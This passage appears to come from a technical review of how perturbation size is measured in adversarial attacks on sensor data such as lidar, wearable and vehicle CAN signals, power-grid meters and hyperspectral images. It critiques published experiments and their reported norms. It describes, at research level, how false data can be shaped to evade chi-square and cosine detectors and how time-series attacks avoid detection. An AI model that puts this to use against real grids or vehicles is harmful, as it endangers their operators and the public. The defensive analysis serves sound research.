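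The centimetre figures come from multiplying the percentage by the distance to the object, so the same percentage permits a shift three times larger at 30 metres than at 10. The calculation also counts the whole L2 norm as movement, although the norm includes brightness, which has different units. The figures are averages per voxel, and if 17,500 voxels each moved by 1.5 centimetres, the L2 norm of the whole scan would be about 2 metres.

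The NuScenes perturbations were about half the size of the KITTI ones but did nearly three times the damage, so an L2 norm from one lidar system is a poor guide to the damage on another. The comparison doesn't show that smaller changes are more harmful, because the detector, the lidar and the number of object types also differed.

Abraha and colleagues emphasise that the average shifts are within typical sensor error. They report no test with random noise of the same L2 norm, which would show how much of the loss comes from the careful choice of direction. They changed the voxel values inside the software, not the raw scan. An attacker outside the vehicle would have to produce those values with real laser returns, and they did not test whether that is possible.

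## Attack experiments on wearable, vehicle and industrial signals

The L2 and L1 norms do not depend on the order of the readings, but in a signal recorded over time, that order distinguishes a knock from a slow drift or a late message.

Suppose a standardised channel records 100 readings of a sine wave that repeats every 50 readings. An attacker could add a single spike where the wave crosses zero, add a drift that grows steadily from zero, add a jitter that alternates up and down, or delay the signal by one reading. The changes in the first three rows below are scaled to have the same L2 norm as the delay.

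| Change | L2 | L1 | L-infinity | Effective support | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1 | 0.992 |
| Drift | 1.26 | 10.8 | 0.22 | 75 | 0.992 |
| Jitter | 1.26 | 12.6 | 0.13 | 100 | 0.992 |
| Delay | 1.26 | 11.3 | 0.18 | 81 | 0.992 |

L1 separates the spike from the drift, the jitter and the delay, which have similar L1 norms. Cosine similarity doesn't separate any of the four. Yet an engineer would probably ignore the delay, which could come from a slow radio link, and would want to know about the drift.

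### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping (DTW) compares two series after stretching and compressing time to line them up. It pairs every reading in each series with at least one reading in the other and keeps the pairs in time order. It also pairs the two first readings with each other and the two last readings with each other. The DTW distance is the smallest sum of squared differences over all such pairings.

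A program finds this total by filling in a table. The entry C(i, j) is the lowest cost of pairing the first i readings of x with the first j readings of x′:

C(i, j) = (xᵢ − x′ⱼ)² + the smallest of C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1) and C(i−1, j−1)

For example, if the clean signal is (0, 2, 0, 0) and the altered one is (0, 0, 3, 0), the altered pulse is one step later and 1 unit higher.

| | x′₁ = 0 | x′₂ = 0 | x′₃ = 3 | x′₄ = 0 |
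|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| x₂ = 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| x₃ = 0 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| x₄ = 0 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 1 |

The bottom right entry is the DTW, which is 1. The best pairing matches x₁ with both x′₁ and x′₂, the two pulses with each other, and both x₃ and x₄ with x′₄, so only the difference in the pulses' heights remains. The squared L2 norm is 13, and the cosine similarity is 0 because the pulses don't overlap. For the sine wave above, the delay has a squared L2 norm of 1.58 but a DTW of only 0.06.

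Some authors compute dynamic time warping (DTW) with absolute differences instead of squared ones. For a single channel, pairing each reading with the one at the same time step then gives the L1 norm. Authors who report DTW should therefore state which version they used.

### A larger set of allowed changes

Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, argue that attacks on signals should have a DTW limit instead of an L2 limit, because a series within the L2 limit may belong to another class, in which case the classifier is right to change its answer. In WISDM, a collection of phone accelerometer recordings, they found pairs of recordings from different activities with an L2 distance of 2 or less. Standard attacks needed a budget of at least 2 to succeed on more than 70% of the recordings. The paper doesn't name the norm of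 that budget. If it was L-infinity, the usual choice for these attacks, the L2 norms of the changes could have been many times larger than 2.

The paper's main theorem states that every series with a squared L2 distance of at most ε from x also has a DTW of at most ε, and that some series meet the DTW limit but not the L2 one. The first part holds because DTW uses the pairing of readings with the smallest total, and the same-time pairing that L2 uses is one of its options. The late pulse is an example of the second part, since it meets a limit of 1 under DTW but not under L2.

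One exception to the second half is a constant clean signal. Every altered reading must then pair with that constant at least once, so stretching time cannot reduce the distance. DTW therefore equals the squared L2 norm, and the two sets are identical. This case matters because many sensors record a flat line for long periods.

The theorem also doesn't support the claim about realism. At the same limit, the DTW set contains every series in the L2 set, including the unrealistic ones, and adds others, some of which are also unrealistic. If a signal is flat apart from one pulse, moving the pulse anywhere within the flat part gives a DTW distance of zero from the original, even if it puts a braking event several seconds late. Belkhouja and colleagues saw a version of this problem when pairings that matched a few readings with very many others produced signals unlike the originals, so they excluded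 the most extreme pairings.

The better argument for DTW is that, in a plot of one dataset, recordings of the same class formed tighter groups under DTW than under L2. But closeness under DTW is an unreliable sign that two multichannel recordings belong to the same class. In the same paper, a classifier that gives each recording the class of its nearest neighbour under DTW was right 56% of the time on Epilepsy, a set of wrist accelerometer recordings, compared with 95% for a neural network. On RacketSports, which comes from a smartwatch, the classifier was right 75% of the time and the network 86%. Scaling may partly explain DTW's lower accuracy, since the channels were not normalised.

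Computing DTW at every step of an attack would be slow, because the table has as many entries as the square of the window length. The attack program instead picks a random pairing of readings at the start and keeps the total distance between paired readings small. DTW is the smallest such total over all pairings, so it can't exceed the total for the random one. The program also favors a large L2 distance, to find changes that an L2 attack would miss, so an L2 norm reported for this attack would be large by design.

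With full access to the classifier, the DTW attack reached its chosen wrong class on every recording in the five main datasets. Ordinary time warping did much less harm. When Belkhouja and colleagues trained networks on their attacks and tested them on randomly stretched and compressed recordings, accuracy was 3 to 6 percentage points lower than on clean recordings. When they trained the networks on random warping instead, accuracy against the DTW attack was only 20% to 52%. The attack works because its changes are chosen carefully, so training on natural variation in speed prepares a network poorly for it.

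The main results are success rates and don't include the size of the changes. The L1 norm and effective support of each altered channel would have shown whether the attack changed long stretches of the signal or only a few readings.

### Quiet stretches of a signal

An L-infinity budget allows the same maximum change at every time step, whether the signal is swinging widely or almost still. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards undetectable adversarial attack on time series classification*, examined how this affects a signal's local shape. They attacked three kinds of neural network on 55 single-channel datasets, with a budget of 0.1.

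In one example of 128 readings, the altered signal kept the original's trend where the original ranged from 0 to 1. Between readings 80 and 120, where the original varied little, the altered signal fluctuated between −0.1 and 0.1 and lost the trend. In most five-reading windows there, its sum of squared deviations was more than five times the original's, so its standard deviation was more than 2.2 times as large.

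A detector can look for this loss of local order without having the clean signal. Kim and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate clean from altered series using two statistics from earlier work, sample entropy and detrended fluctuation analysis. Sample entropy finds pairs of short pieces of the signal that match closely and checks how often they still match when each is one reading longer. The more often they do, the more regular the signal and the lower its score. Detrended fluctuation analysis adds up the signal's deviations from its mean, fits straight lines to short sections of the running total and measures how far the total is from those lines.

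| Attack | Fully connected network | Convolutional network | Recurrent network (LSTM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Basic iterative method | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Trend-adaptive attack | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

The table gives the detector's average accuracy, where guessing would score 0.50. The basic iterative method repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps. For the two standard attacks, we use averages of 0.87 and 0.82, calculated across the three networks from the paper's table. One passage of the paper gives lower averages of 0.83 and 0.79.

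These averages cover large differences between signals. For attacks on the convolutional network:

| Signal | Fast gradient sign | Basic iterative | Trend-adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor manufacturing (Wafer) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Engine noise (FordA) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Household power use (PowerCons) | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Heartbeats (ECG200) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Attacks with the same budget of 0.1 were easy to detect in the first two signals and almost undetectable in the heartbeats. The L-infinity norm alone is therefore a poor guide to detection, even when every attack uses the same program.

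The researchers designed the trend-adaptive attack themselves. It penalises changes that exceed a local limit, which is the budget multiplied by the ratio of the signal's local spread to its largest spread. With a budget of 0.1, a stretch with a tenth of the largest spread gets a limit of 0.01. The attack also changes the signal only in the intervals where the classifier's error is most sensitive to changes.

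Four attacks on the 128-reading example help to separate the effect of sparsity from the effect of size:

| Signal | Readings changed | Sample entropy | Fluctuation | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | – |
| Basic iterative | 128 | 0.30 | 0.11 | Yes |
| Basic iterative, needless changes removed | 65 | 0.29 | 0.09 | Yes |
| SparseFool | 4 | 0.08 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Trend-adaptive | 5 | 0.08 | 0.08 | No |

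SparseFool is an attack that keeps the L0 count low but doesn't limit the size of each change. It altered fewer readings than the trend-adaptive attack, yet the detector still caught it because its few large changes disturbed the running total. Neither a low L0 count nor a low L-infinity norm is enough to hide an attack on a signal.

Kim and colleagues report the share of readings changed but not L1 or L2. In this example, the budget limits the basic iterative attack to an L1 norm of 12.8 and an L2 norm of 1.13, while a change to five readings can reach at most 0.5 and 0.22. Reporting either norm would have shown how much smaller the trend-adaptive change was, but explaining why SparseFool failed also requires the L-infinity norm. Cosine similarity would help only over short windows, because a budget of 0.1 barely changes the direction of a whole vector whose readings are mostly much larger,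 but can reverse the direction of a quiet stretch whose readings are all below 0.1.

The paper doesn't describe rescaling the series to a common spread, so a budget of 0.1 may be a larger relative change in some datasets than in others. This could explain part of the difference between the engine and heartbeat results.

### Local and high-frequency changes

A second attack from 2025, SFAttack, also concentrates its changes in time but tries to hide them differently. In *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations*, Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) start from shapelets, the segments of a signal that best distinguish one class from another. SFAttack puts most of its change inside the shapelet and a tenth as much, measured in L2, outside it. Gu, Zhong and colleagues set the shapelet's length to half the series, so the changes are less local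 than the title suggests.

The program then removes slow changes, such as drifts and level shifts, from the perturbation and leaves the jitter. It uses a discrete cosine transform to express the perturbation as a sum of waves of different frequencies, deletes the quarter with the lowest frequencies, and scales up the rest to restore the L2 norm.

Gu and colleagues tested the attack on datasets of heartbeats, hand gestures and speech sounds, using three classifiers on each dataset. The table compares the attack with projected gradient descent, a standard attack that takes many small steps within a limit, for one classifier per dataset.

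| Signal and classifier | Attack | Success | L2 | DTW | Low-frequency part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats, TCN | Standard | 84.6% | 13.28 | 194.3 | 4.10 |
| Heartbeats, TCN | SFAttack | 83.5% | 10.34 | 150.5 | 2.27 |
| Gestures, InceptionTime | Standard | 76.2% | 17.75 | 152.3 | 6.05 |
| Gestures, InceptionTime | SFAttack | 75.4% | 13.61 | 125.9 | 2.86 |
| Speech, MiniRocket | Standard | 91.5% | 6.25 | 25.5 | 1.61 |
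| Speech, MiniRocket | SFAttack | 91.7% | 4.59 | 21.7 | 0.71 |

The paper reports an overall L2 reduction of about 17.4%. The reduction ranges from 6% to 23% when measured against the best of six other attacks in each of the nine combinations. On heartbeats with InceptionTime, replacing the shapelet with a random segment of the same length raised L2 by 15%. Leaving out the frequency filter raised L2 by 11% and more than doubled the low-frequency part.

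The absolute sizes are harder to trust, because the reported L2 figures run from about 4.6 to 24 even though the stated L2 budget is 0.25 for every attack. Comparisons within a column may still be fair if the researchers computed every figure the same way, but an engineer could not use these figures to set a limit for a real device.

The evidence on visibility is also indirect. Deleting the low frequencies automatically lowers the score on the low-frequency part, and Gu and colleagues had no one look at the altered signals. They assume that viewers notice slow changes more than fast ones, which may be true of a busy signal. In a quiet stretch, however, fast jitter raised the sample entropy in the experiments by Kim and colleagues. SFAttack could therefore be harder for a person to see but easier for Kim and colleagues' detector to catch, though neither group tested this combination.

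L1 would have been useful here because the attack is meant to be local. With it, a reader could calculate the effective support and check how much of the change falls in a few places. The paper uses cosine similarity only to choose which wrong class to target. This compares two different recordings, so it does not measure the size of the perturbation. The printed formula selects the recording with the lowest similarity, although the text describes targeting the most similar class.

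### Distance from the rest of the class

All the measures so far compare an altered signal with the original. But a person watching a monitor usually has no original, only a sense of what such signals normally look like. Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) built a measure on this idea in *TSFool* and called it the camouflage coefficient.

The centre of a class is the reading-by-reading average of all its test recordings. A signal's relative distance from a class is its distance from that centre divided by the typical distance for the class. The coefficient is the altered signal's relative distance from its true class divided by its relative distance from the class the network wrongly chose. If a signal lies 4 units from its own centre, where 5 is typical, and 6 units from the other centre, where 6 is typical, the coefficient is 0.8 / 1 = 0.8. A coefficient above 1 means that the altered signal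 is relatively closer to the wrong class, so the network's answer is not surprising.

Wang and colleagues compared their attack with nine others on recurrent networks, averaging over ten datasets. Six of the results were:

| Attack | Success | Relative size of change | Camouflage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 72.1% | 37.1% | 1.08 |
| DeepFool | 81.6% | 21.5% | 1.01 |
| Transfer from another network | 19.5% | 7.7% | 1.20 |
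| Carlini and Wagner | 69.9% | 5.2% | 0.94 |
| TSFool | 87.8% | 4.6% | 0.81 |
| Boundary attack | 79.0% | 3.0% | 0.88 |

The two measures rank the attacks differently. The transfer attack made much smaller changes than DeepFool but left the signals further from their own class. The boundary attack made the smallest changes, but TSFool's altered signals were closer to their own class.

Part of TSFool's advantage comes from its choice of starting recordings. It looks for recordings that the network already misclassifies although they resemble the rest of their class, then shifts a nearby, correctly classified recording slightly towards one of them. The other attacks started from ordinary test recordings. In a separate test, the researchers ran those attacks on TSFool's starting recordings, and they report that the comparison was fair.

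The relative size divides the norm of the change by the sum, over all time steps, of the range of values in the dataset, so that datasets with different units can be compared. With L1 in the numerator, the ratio is a kind of average change. With L2, it would shrink as the series got longer, as in the earlier examples of dividing by n. The paper's formula doesn't specify the norm, and naming L1 would have made the column's meaning clear.

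The camouflage coefficient also depends on timing. If the heartbeats in a class peak at slightly different moments, their average has a low, wide peak that matches none of them, so a realistic recording can lie far from the centre. Aligning the recordings with DTW before averaging might help, but it would also hide any change in timing.

### Brake and engine messages

Few studies of signals report several norms side by side. *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025) does so for messages from a Kia Soul. A car's control units broadcast their readings on a shared network, the CAN bus. Messages don't identify their sender, so a compromised unit can broadcast false readings.

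The researchers cut about 1,900 seconds of driving data into ten-second windows of 20 signals, including engine speed, steering angle and battery voltage. In half of the windows, they replaced one second of readings in 11 signals with random values from each signal's normal range. They trained an LSTM network to detect the falsified windows. The attacker then had to alter a falsified window so that the network would classify it as normal.

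| Attack | Success | L0 count | L2 as printed | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient, L2 budget | 63% | 4,338 | 67.3 | 4.85 |
| Basic iterative, L2 budget | 68% | 2,705 | 77.9 | 5.04 |
| Fast gradient sign, L-infinity budget | 99% | 17,199 | 2,199,559 | 13.00 |
| Basic iterative, L-infinity budget | 99% | 17,952 | 1,450,621 | 13.00 |
| DeepFool | 99% | 6,648 | 53.7 | 3.54 |
| Modified DeepFool | 99% | 6,544 | 38.7 | 3.00 |

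The first four attacks had a budget of 13 in the norm shown. DeepFool has no fixed budget and moves the input towards the nearest point where the network's classification would change. The researchers' modified version limits the gradient and halves each step. Among the attacks that succeeded 99% of the time, this version has the lowest values in all three norms. The researchers say it has the lowest values overall, but both attacks with an L2 budget changed fewer readings.

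Comparing the printed norms shows that the L2 column can't be right as labelled. If 17,199 readings change by at most 13 each, the L2 norm is at most 13 × √17,199, or about 1,705, not 2.2 million. The column probably holds squared L2 norms. The square root of 2,199,559 is 1,483, which is below that limit, and the square root of 67.3 is 8.2, which is within that attack's budget of 13, while 67.3 is not. If so, the modified DeepFool reduced the L2 norm by about 15%, although the printed figures differ by 28%.

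All of these norms measure the change from the falsified window to the disguised one. They leave out the change the attacker made first by injecting false data, which may be far larger. The total error in the car's readings is the difference between the disguised window and the original drive.

Dang and colleagues convert the messages to physical units and don't describe standardising them afterwards. An L-infinity budget of 13 therefore allows engine speed to change by 13 revolutions per minute, which is trivial, but it also allows a change of 13 volts in a battery that normally supplies 12 to 14. Three of the signals, including the brake status, have only two bits, so their values can't exceed 3 and no valid message could change them by 13.

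L1 would have added a good deal of information about how widely the changes were spread. A single perturbation with the modified DeepFool's figures, taking 38.7 as the squared L2 norm, could have an effective support between about 5 and 5,100. The attack may have changed a handful of readings substantially and thousands by amounts that rounding would remove, or it may have changed one reading by 3 and spread the rest of the change evenly. Cosine similarity would have added almost nothing unless the signals were standardised. A window holds about 1,000 readings of each signal, and if engine speed is near 2,000 revolutions per minute, that channel alone gives the vector a length of about 63,000. Even the change of 1,483 would rotate the vector by less than 1.4 degrees.

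The choice of norm didn't predict whether a defence worked against another attack, either. After Dang and colleagues trained the network on basic iterative attacks with an L2 budget, it classified 99.5% of windows correctly under that attack but only 25.3% under DeepFool, which also uses L2 and tries to minimise it. Training only on examples that were difficult for the network raised accuracy under DeepFool to 93.2%. Consecutive windows share nine of their ten seconds, and the researchers don't report whether they prevented overlap between the training and test sets, so all of these accuracies may be too high.

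### Control of only some wearable sensors

A person may wear sensors on the chest, wrist and ankle, and an attacker may control only one of them, through its radio link or, for a motion sensor, by playing sound at it. The attacker can then change only that sensor's readings. How much this limits the attack depends on which norm defines the perturbation budget.

Suppose a classifier reads three axes from each of three sensors over 128 time steps, for a total of 1,152 numbers, 384 of them from the wrist. For a small change, the largest possible gain is still the budget times the dual norm of the gradient, but the norm now includes only the gradient entries for the sensor under attack. The table gives this gain as a share of the largest gain possible from attacking all three sensors with the same budget.

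| Classifier and sensor under attack | L1 budget | L2 budget | L-infinity budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally sensitive everywhere, wrist | 100% | 58% | 33% |
| Twice as sensitive to the ankle, wrist | 50% | 41% | 25% |
| Twice as sensitive to the ankle, ankle | 100% | 82% | 50% |

An L1 attacker who controls only one sensor is as strong as one who controls all three, provided that sensor includes the most sensitive reading. Losing the other two sensors weakens an L-infinity attacker much more, because the attacker can't move their unused budget to the wrist. A test that lets an L-infinity attack change every channel may therefore greatly overstate the danger from one stolen wristband. These figures hold for a linear model and small changes. Real attack success rates could be higher or lower, since a classifier may ignore the wrist entirely for some activities and depend on it for others.

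Averaging over the whole vector also makes an attack on one sensor look milder than it is. If only the wrist readings change, each by 0.1, the root mean square and mean absolute changes are both 0.1 at the wrist, but over all three sensors they fall to 0.058 and 0.033. Cosine similarity has the same problem. If the three sensors' readings have equal L2 norms and the attacker rotates the wrist's readings by 30 degrees, the whole vector rotates by only 17 degrees. Calculating a separate value for each sensor avoids this, and a grouped norm can then combine the values without hiding how many sensors the attacker targeted.

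Even separate values for each sensor don't measure how the sensors' readings relate to each other. Walking produces a shared rhythm at the chest, wrist and ankle. An attacker who makes the wrist appear still while the other two keep moving may need only a moderate change in any norm, but a program that compares the three rhythms could detect the mismatch.

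## Cosine similarity tested on power-grid measurements and spectra

The readings from a power grid's meters must be consistent with one another, because the power flowing into a junction equals the power flowing out. Operators check each set of readings for consistency, usually with a form of the L2 norm. An attacker who knows how the meters relate can change several readings together so that they remain consistent, which engineers call false data injection. Since 2015, several groups have proposed using cosine similarity to detect it.

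### The chi-square test

A chi-square detector starts from the residual, the differences r₁ to rₘ between the m readings and the values a model expects. If the errors in the channels are independent and channel i normally has an error with standard deviation σᵢ, the detector computes

g = (r₁/σ₁)² + … + (rₘ/σₘ)²

This is the squared L2 norm of the residual after dividing each channel by its normal error. The division removes the units and makes an error of 1 volt count for more on a precise meter than on a noisy one. If the errors in different channels are correlated, the formula becomes g = rᵀP⁻¹r, where P is the covariance matrix of the errors. This is still a squared L2 norm, taken after converting the residual into independent errors with standard deviation 1.

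When no one is attacking and the noise is Gaussian, g follows a chi-square distribution, which gives the test its name and lets an engineer set the threshold from an acceptable false-alarm rate. With three independent channels, a threshold of 11.3 gives false alarms in 1% of checks.

### Fitted and predicted readings

A program can compute the expected values by fitting a model to the current readings. The residual, here called the fit residual, then measures how inconsistent those readings are with one another. The program can instead predict the current readings from earlier ones, usually with a Kalman filter. The residual is then called the prediction gap, and it measures how much the readings have changed unexpectedly.

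Suppose three meters measure two currents, a and b, and their sum. They read (10, 5, 15), and the predicted next readings are the same. The table compares three changes an attacker could make.

| Altered readings | L2 norm of fit residual | L2 norm of prediction gap | Cosine with prediction | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (11, 5.5, 16.5) | 0 | 1.87 | 1 | 0° |
| (11, 5, 16) | 0 | 1.41 | 0.9997 | 1.3° |
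| (10, 5, 16) | 0.58 | 1 | 0.9995 | 1.8° |

The first two changes leave no fit residual because the third meter still equals the sum of the other two. The first change multiplies every reading by 1.1. Cosine similarity ignores rescaling, so only the L2 norm of the prediction gap reveals this change. The third change breaks the sum, and the least-squares fit spreads the discrepancy of 1 equally over the three meters. L2 and the angle rank the three changes in opposite orders.

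If each meter's prediction gap normally has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the three changes give chi-square values of 87.5, 50 and 25, all far above the threshold of 11.3. A cosine test with the same false-alarm rate needs a threshold of about 1.9 degrees, so it would miss all three.

Cosine has a small advantage when a change is entirely sideways, because it ignores noise along the reading. In this example, it would detect a sideways change of 0.61, whereas chi-square would detect one only from 0.67. Switching from the fit residual to the prediction gap helps much more, because it lets chi-square detect the first two changes.

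### The 2015 comparison

*Detection of False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Communication Systems* (Rawat and Bajracharya, 2015) uses the same kind of model as Fawzi and colleagues, in which a matrix, here called H, converts the grid's state s into readings. An attacker can add Hc to the readings, for any list of numbers c, without changing the fit residual, because the altered readings match the state s + c. In the three-meter example, c is (1, 0.5) for the first attack and (1, 0) for the second.

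Rawat and Bajracharya used a Kalman filter to estimate the expected readings, then compared them with the actual readings using chi-square and cosine similarity, each with its own threshold. Their test signal was a simulated 60-hertz sine wave with an amplitude of 1 volt, 2,000 samples per second and added Gaussian noise. They ran the simulation with no attack, with random false readings and with false data injection, and started some of the attacks halfway through. Both tests detected the random attacks, but only cosine similarity detected the false data injection.

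This is weak evidence for cosine similarity. The conference slides on the work give no threshold values or false-alarm rates, so chi-square may have missed the attack only because its threshold was looser. The simulation also uses a single sine wave, with no other meters to compare it against. Any false reading therefore has the form Hc, and the simulation leaves out the requirement that meters agree, which makes false data injection difficult in a real grid.

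The outcome also depends on what false data the attacker injects. If the attacker raised the amplitude from 1 to 1.5 volts and the prediction stayed the same, the cosine over a window of readings would still be 1. Delaying the wave by one sample would shift it by 10.8 degrees of its cycle and lower the cosine to 0.98.

### Attacks that escape both tests

Manchuri and Patel (2019) replied in *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks on CPS Using Coded Cosine Similarity* that some attacks escape both chi-square and cosine similarity detectors. Manchuri (2018) had already derived such attacks for control systems in *Improving the Detection Rate of Cosine Similarity detector in False Data Injection*.

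The attacks exploit the fact that a Kalman filter moves its estimate part of the way towards each new reading, so a false reading also alters later predictions. Suppose a filter tracks the position of a parked vehicle and moves its estimate 70% of the way to each reading. An attacker who always reports a position 0.5 metres beyond the prediction shifts the estimate by 0.35 metres per step. After 100 steps the estimate is wrong by 35 metres, although no reading was more than 0.5 metres from the prediction.

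The attacker in Manchuri's derivation knows the system's matrices and uses them to calculate, at each step, how far the false readings have already displaced the next prediction. The attacker then adds the same displacement to the next reading. The gap between the reading and the prediction then contains only ordinary noise, so the chi-square test can't detect the attack. The two also point in nearly the same direction, so their cosine similarity stays close to 1 (Manchuri gets exactly 1 by neglecting the noise). The error can keep growing only if the system has some quantity that doesn't return to its old value by itself, such as a vehicle's position.

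Manchuri simulated a vehicle with a position sensor and a velocity sensor and falsified only the position readings. At three noise levels, the chi-square test detected attacks about as often as it raised false alarms, which is no better than guessing. The cosine test classified everything as normal.

Both works counter the attack by encoding the sensor readings. The sensors multiply them by a secret matrix before sending them, and the control centre multiplies what it receives by the inverse matrix. This restores genuine readings exactly but distorts anything an attacker added on the way. Adding a secret number to each reading and subtracting it later would not work, because the subtraction would leave the attack unchanged.

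For example, suppose the decoding step multiplies the three meters' numbers by 2, 1 and 0.5. If an attacker adds (1, 0.5, 1.5) in transit, decoding changes the addition to (2, 0.5, 0.75), and the decoded readings are (12, 5.5, 15.75). The first two no longer add up to the third. The L2 norm of the fit residual rises from 0 to 1.01, and the angle to the prediction rises from 0 to 3.5 degrees. The factors must differ between meters, because doubling the whole attack would keep it consistent.

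Manchuri chose factors of 0.5 for velocity and 9.5 for position, so a false offset of 1 metre in position became 9.5 metres after decoding. Both tests then detected attacks better, though less well as the noise increased. Manchuri and Patel randomized the code so that an attacker could not learn it, and they call the cosine test's resulting performance promising.

The code has two weaknesses that follow from the algebra. It does not protect against tampering with the sensor itself, because encoding and decoding return the false reading unchanged. It also fails if an attacker multiplies all the transmitted numbers by 1.1. Decoding then gives 1.1 times the true readings whatever the secret matrix is, so the fit residual is still zero and the cosine with an unaffected prediction is still 1. A chi-square test on the prediction gap could catch this attack if it began suddenly.

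### Cosine ratios and genuine faults

Later detectors look for a sudden change in the cosine. In *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks in smart grids based on cubature*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) divide the cosine between the actual and predicted readings by its initial value. An attack changes the readings at once, but the Kalman prediction lags, so the ratio jumps. They tested this in simulation on a standard 14-bus grid. The method depends on the attack being sudden, since a slow one gives the prediction time to follow.

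*Detection of false data injection attacks on power systems based on measurement-eigenvalue* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies the same ratio to a simulated 39-bus grid. It assumes that an attacker can't know the grid's exact state, because loads change constantly and the control centre protects its estimates. The false readings are therefore slightly inconsistent, but not enough to trigger the standard bad-data test.

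In normal operation, with loads fluctuating by 1%, the ratio stayed between 0.99 and 1.01. Zhu and colleagues set the alarm limits at 0.98 and 1.02. The ratio crossed them in all three simulated attacks, which falsified branch power, generator power and frequency. It also crossed them in all three genuine faults, which were a disconnected line, a disconnected generator and a node split in two.

The limits leave room for large attacks. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so a normal ratio of 1.01 means the starting cosine was at most about 0.99. If it was 0.99, the lower limit corresponds to a cosine of 0.97, or an angle of 14 degrees. Readings would then pass if their L2 distance from the prediction was below 24% of the prediction's length, and the upper limit would never trigger an alarm. The reading vector also combines powers, voltages and phase angles, so the channels with the largest numbers dominate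 the cosine unless an engineer scales them.

Zhu and colleagues added a second test to separate attacks from faults, the cosine similarity between selected fit residuals before and after the event. They reasoned that an attacker changes as few readings as possible, which leaves most residuals unchanged, while a fault disturbs many of them irregularly. They classified an event as an attack if the cosine was at least 0.8 and as a fault otherwise. In the simulation, this separated the three attacks from the three faults.

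The second test may not work as well in a real control room. In the derivation, both residuals come from the same noisy readings, with and without the attack. An operator can only compare the current residual with an earlier one, which contains different noise. The simulated grid has 122 measurements and 77 unknowns, which leaves 45 independent errors. If these were pure noise, the cosine between two successive residuals would typically be within about 0.15 of zero even during an attack, and the test would classify every alarm as a fault. The test can work only if the residuals have a stable part, such as a constant calibration error. Zhu and colleagues claim a high detection rate and few false alarms, but they report only individual events, not rates.

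### Spectral angle and brightness

Cosine similarity is better justified for hyperspectral cameras, which measure the light at each pixel in dozens or hundreds of narrow wavelength bands. Each pixel's readings form a vector called its spectrum. The spectral angle between two spectra is the angle whose cosine is their cosine similarity.

A material reflects a characteristic share of the light in each band, so its spectrum has a characteristic direction. If a cloud halves the light in every band, the spectrum's length halves but its direction stays the same, so the spectral angle between the original and dimmed spectra is zero.

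Real changes in lighting alter the angle somewhat because they don't affect every band in the same proportion. If haze adds 0.05 to each band of a pixel with readings (0.1, 0.2, 0.4), the readings become (0.15, 0.25, 0.45). The L2 norm of this change is only 0.09, compared with 0.23 for halving the light, but the angle is 4.4 degrees. Subtracting an average spectrum from every pixel, as some software does before classification, also makes the angle sensitive to changes in brightness.

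Cosine similarity ignores brightness, which helps identify a material under varying light. This is a disadvantage when brightness distinguishes two materials, such as light and dark concrete, because an attacker could make the spectrum of one match that of the other without changing its angle.

### Attacks that bring classes closer together

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used spectral angles to study why attacks on land-cover classifiers succeed. They averaged the spectra in each class, measured the angle from that average to the average of every other class, and took the mean of these angles. They then repeated the calculation on attacked images.

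The attacks made the classes more alike in a nine-class scene of Pavia University. The mean angle fell from 65.0 to 49.9 degrees for meadows and from 70.7 to 54.2 degrees for bare soil. Even after adversarial training, the classifier's errors were concentrated in one class, and it misclassified many pixels from other classes as meadows. Zhang and colleagues did not see this concentration in two sets of ordinary satellite images.

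These angles measure how far apart the classes are, not how far the attack turned any single pixel's spectrum. An L-infinity budget of 8/255, not an angle, limited the attack. If the bands range from 0 to 1 and a spectrum has a root mean square of 0.25, this budget can turn it by at most 7.2 degrees, so two such spectra could move about 14 degrees closer together. The measured reductions of 15 and 16 degrees are therefore plausible for somewhat darker spectra.

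The attacked spectra had a jagged, sawtooth shape, whereas neighbouring bands in a natural spectrum usually have similar values. Neither the angle nor the norms depend on the order of the bands, so capturing this difference requires a separate measure of smoothness.

Zhang and colleagues also used the angles in training. They divided the error for each class by that class's mean angle, which gives more weight to classes that resemble others, and added the result to the usual training error. The table gives accuracy under a 50-step attack.

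| Scene | Adversarial training | With angle weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Pavia University | 75.3% | 80.2% |
| Salinas | 86.4% | 86.5% |
| Houston | 34.2% | 44.0% |
| Washington DC | 77.9% | 89.6% |

Accuracy rose in all four scenes, though hardly at all in Salinas. The angles may not explain the gain, because averaging the error over classes also gives rare classes more weight. Replacing all the angles with one constant would separate the two effects. For meadows and bare soil, the angles change the relative weight by only 9%.

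### Medical images

*Adversarial Attacks on Medical Hyperspectral Imaging Exploiting Spectral Spatial Dependencies and Multiscale* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) attacks classifiers that detect tumours in images of the brain and bile duct. The attack is meant to make the classifier label tumour pixels as normal. It averages the gradient over neighbouring pixels and works at several image resolutions, so that the changes follow the structure of the tissue.

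On the brain images, one classifier correctly identified 8.0% of tumour pixels under this attack, compared with 13.5% to 17.8% under three earlier attacks. Gu and colleagues limited the L-infinity norm of the changes to 0.01. They reported an L0 count of 1,896 and an L2 norm of 7.8, both lower than for the other three attacks.

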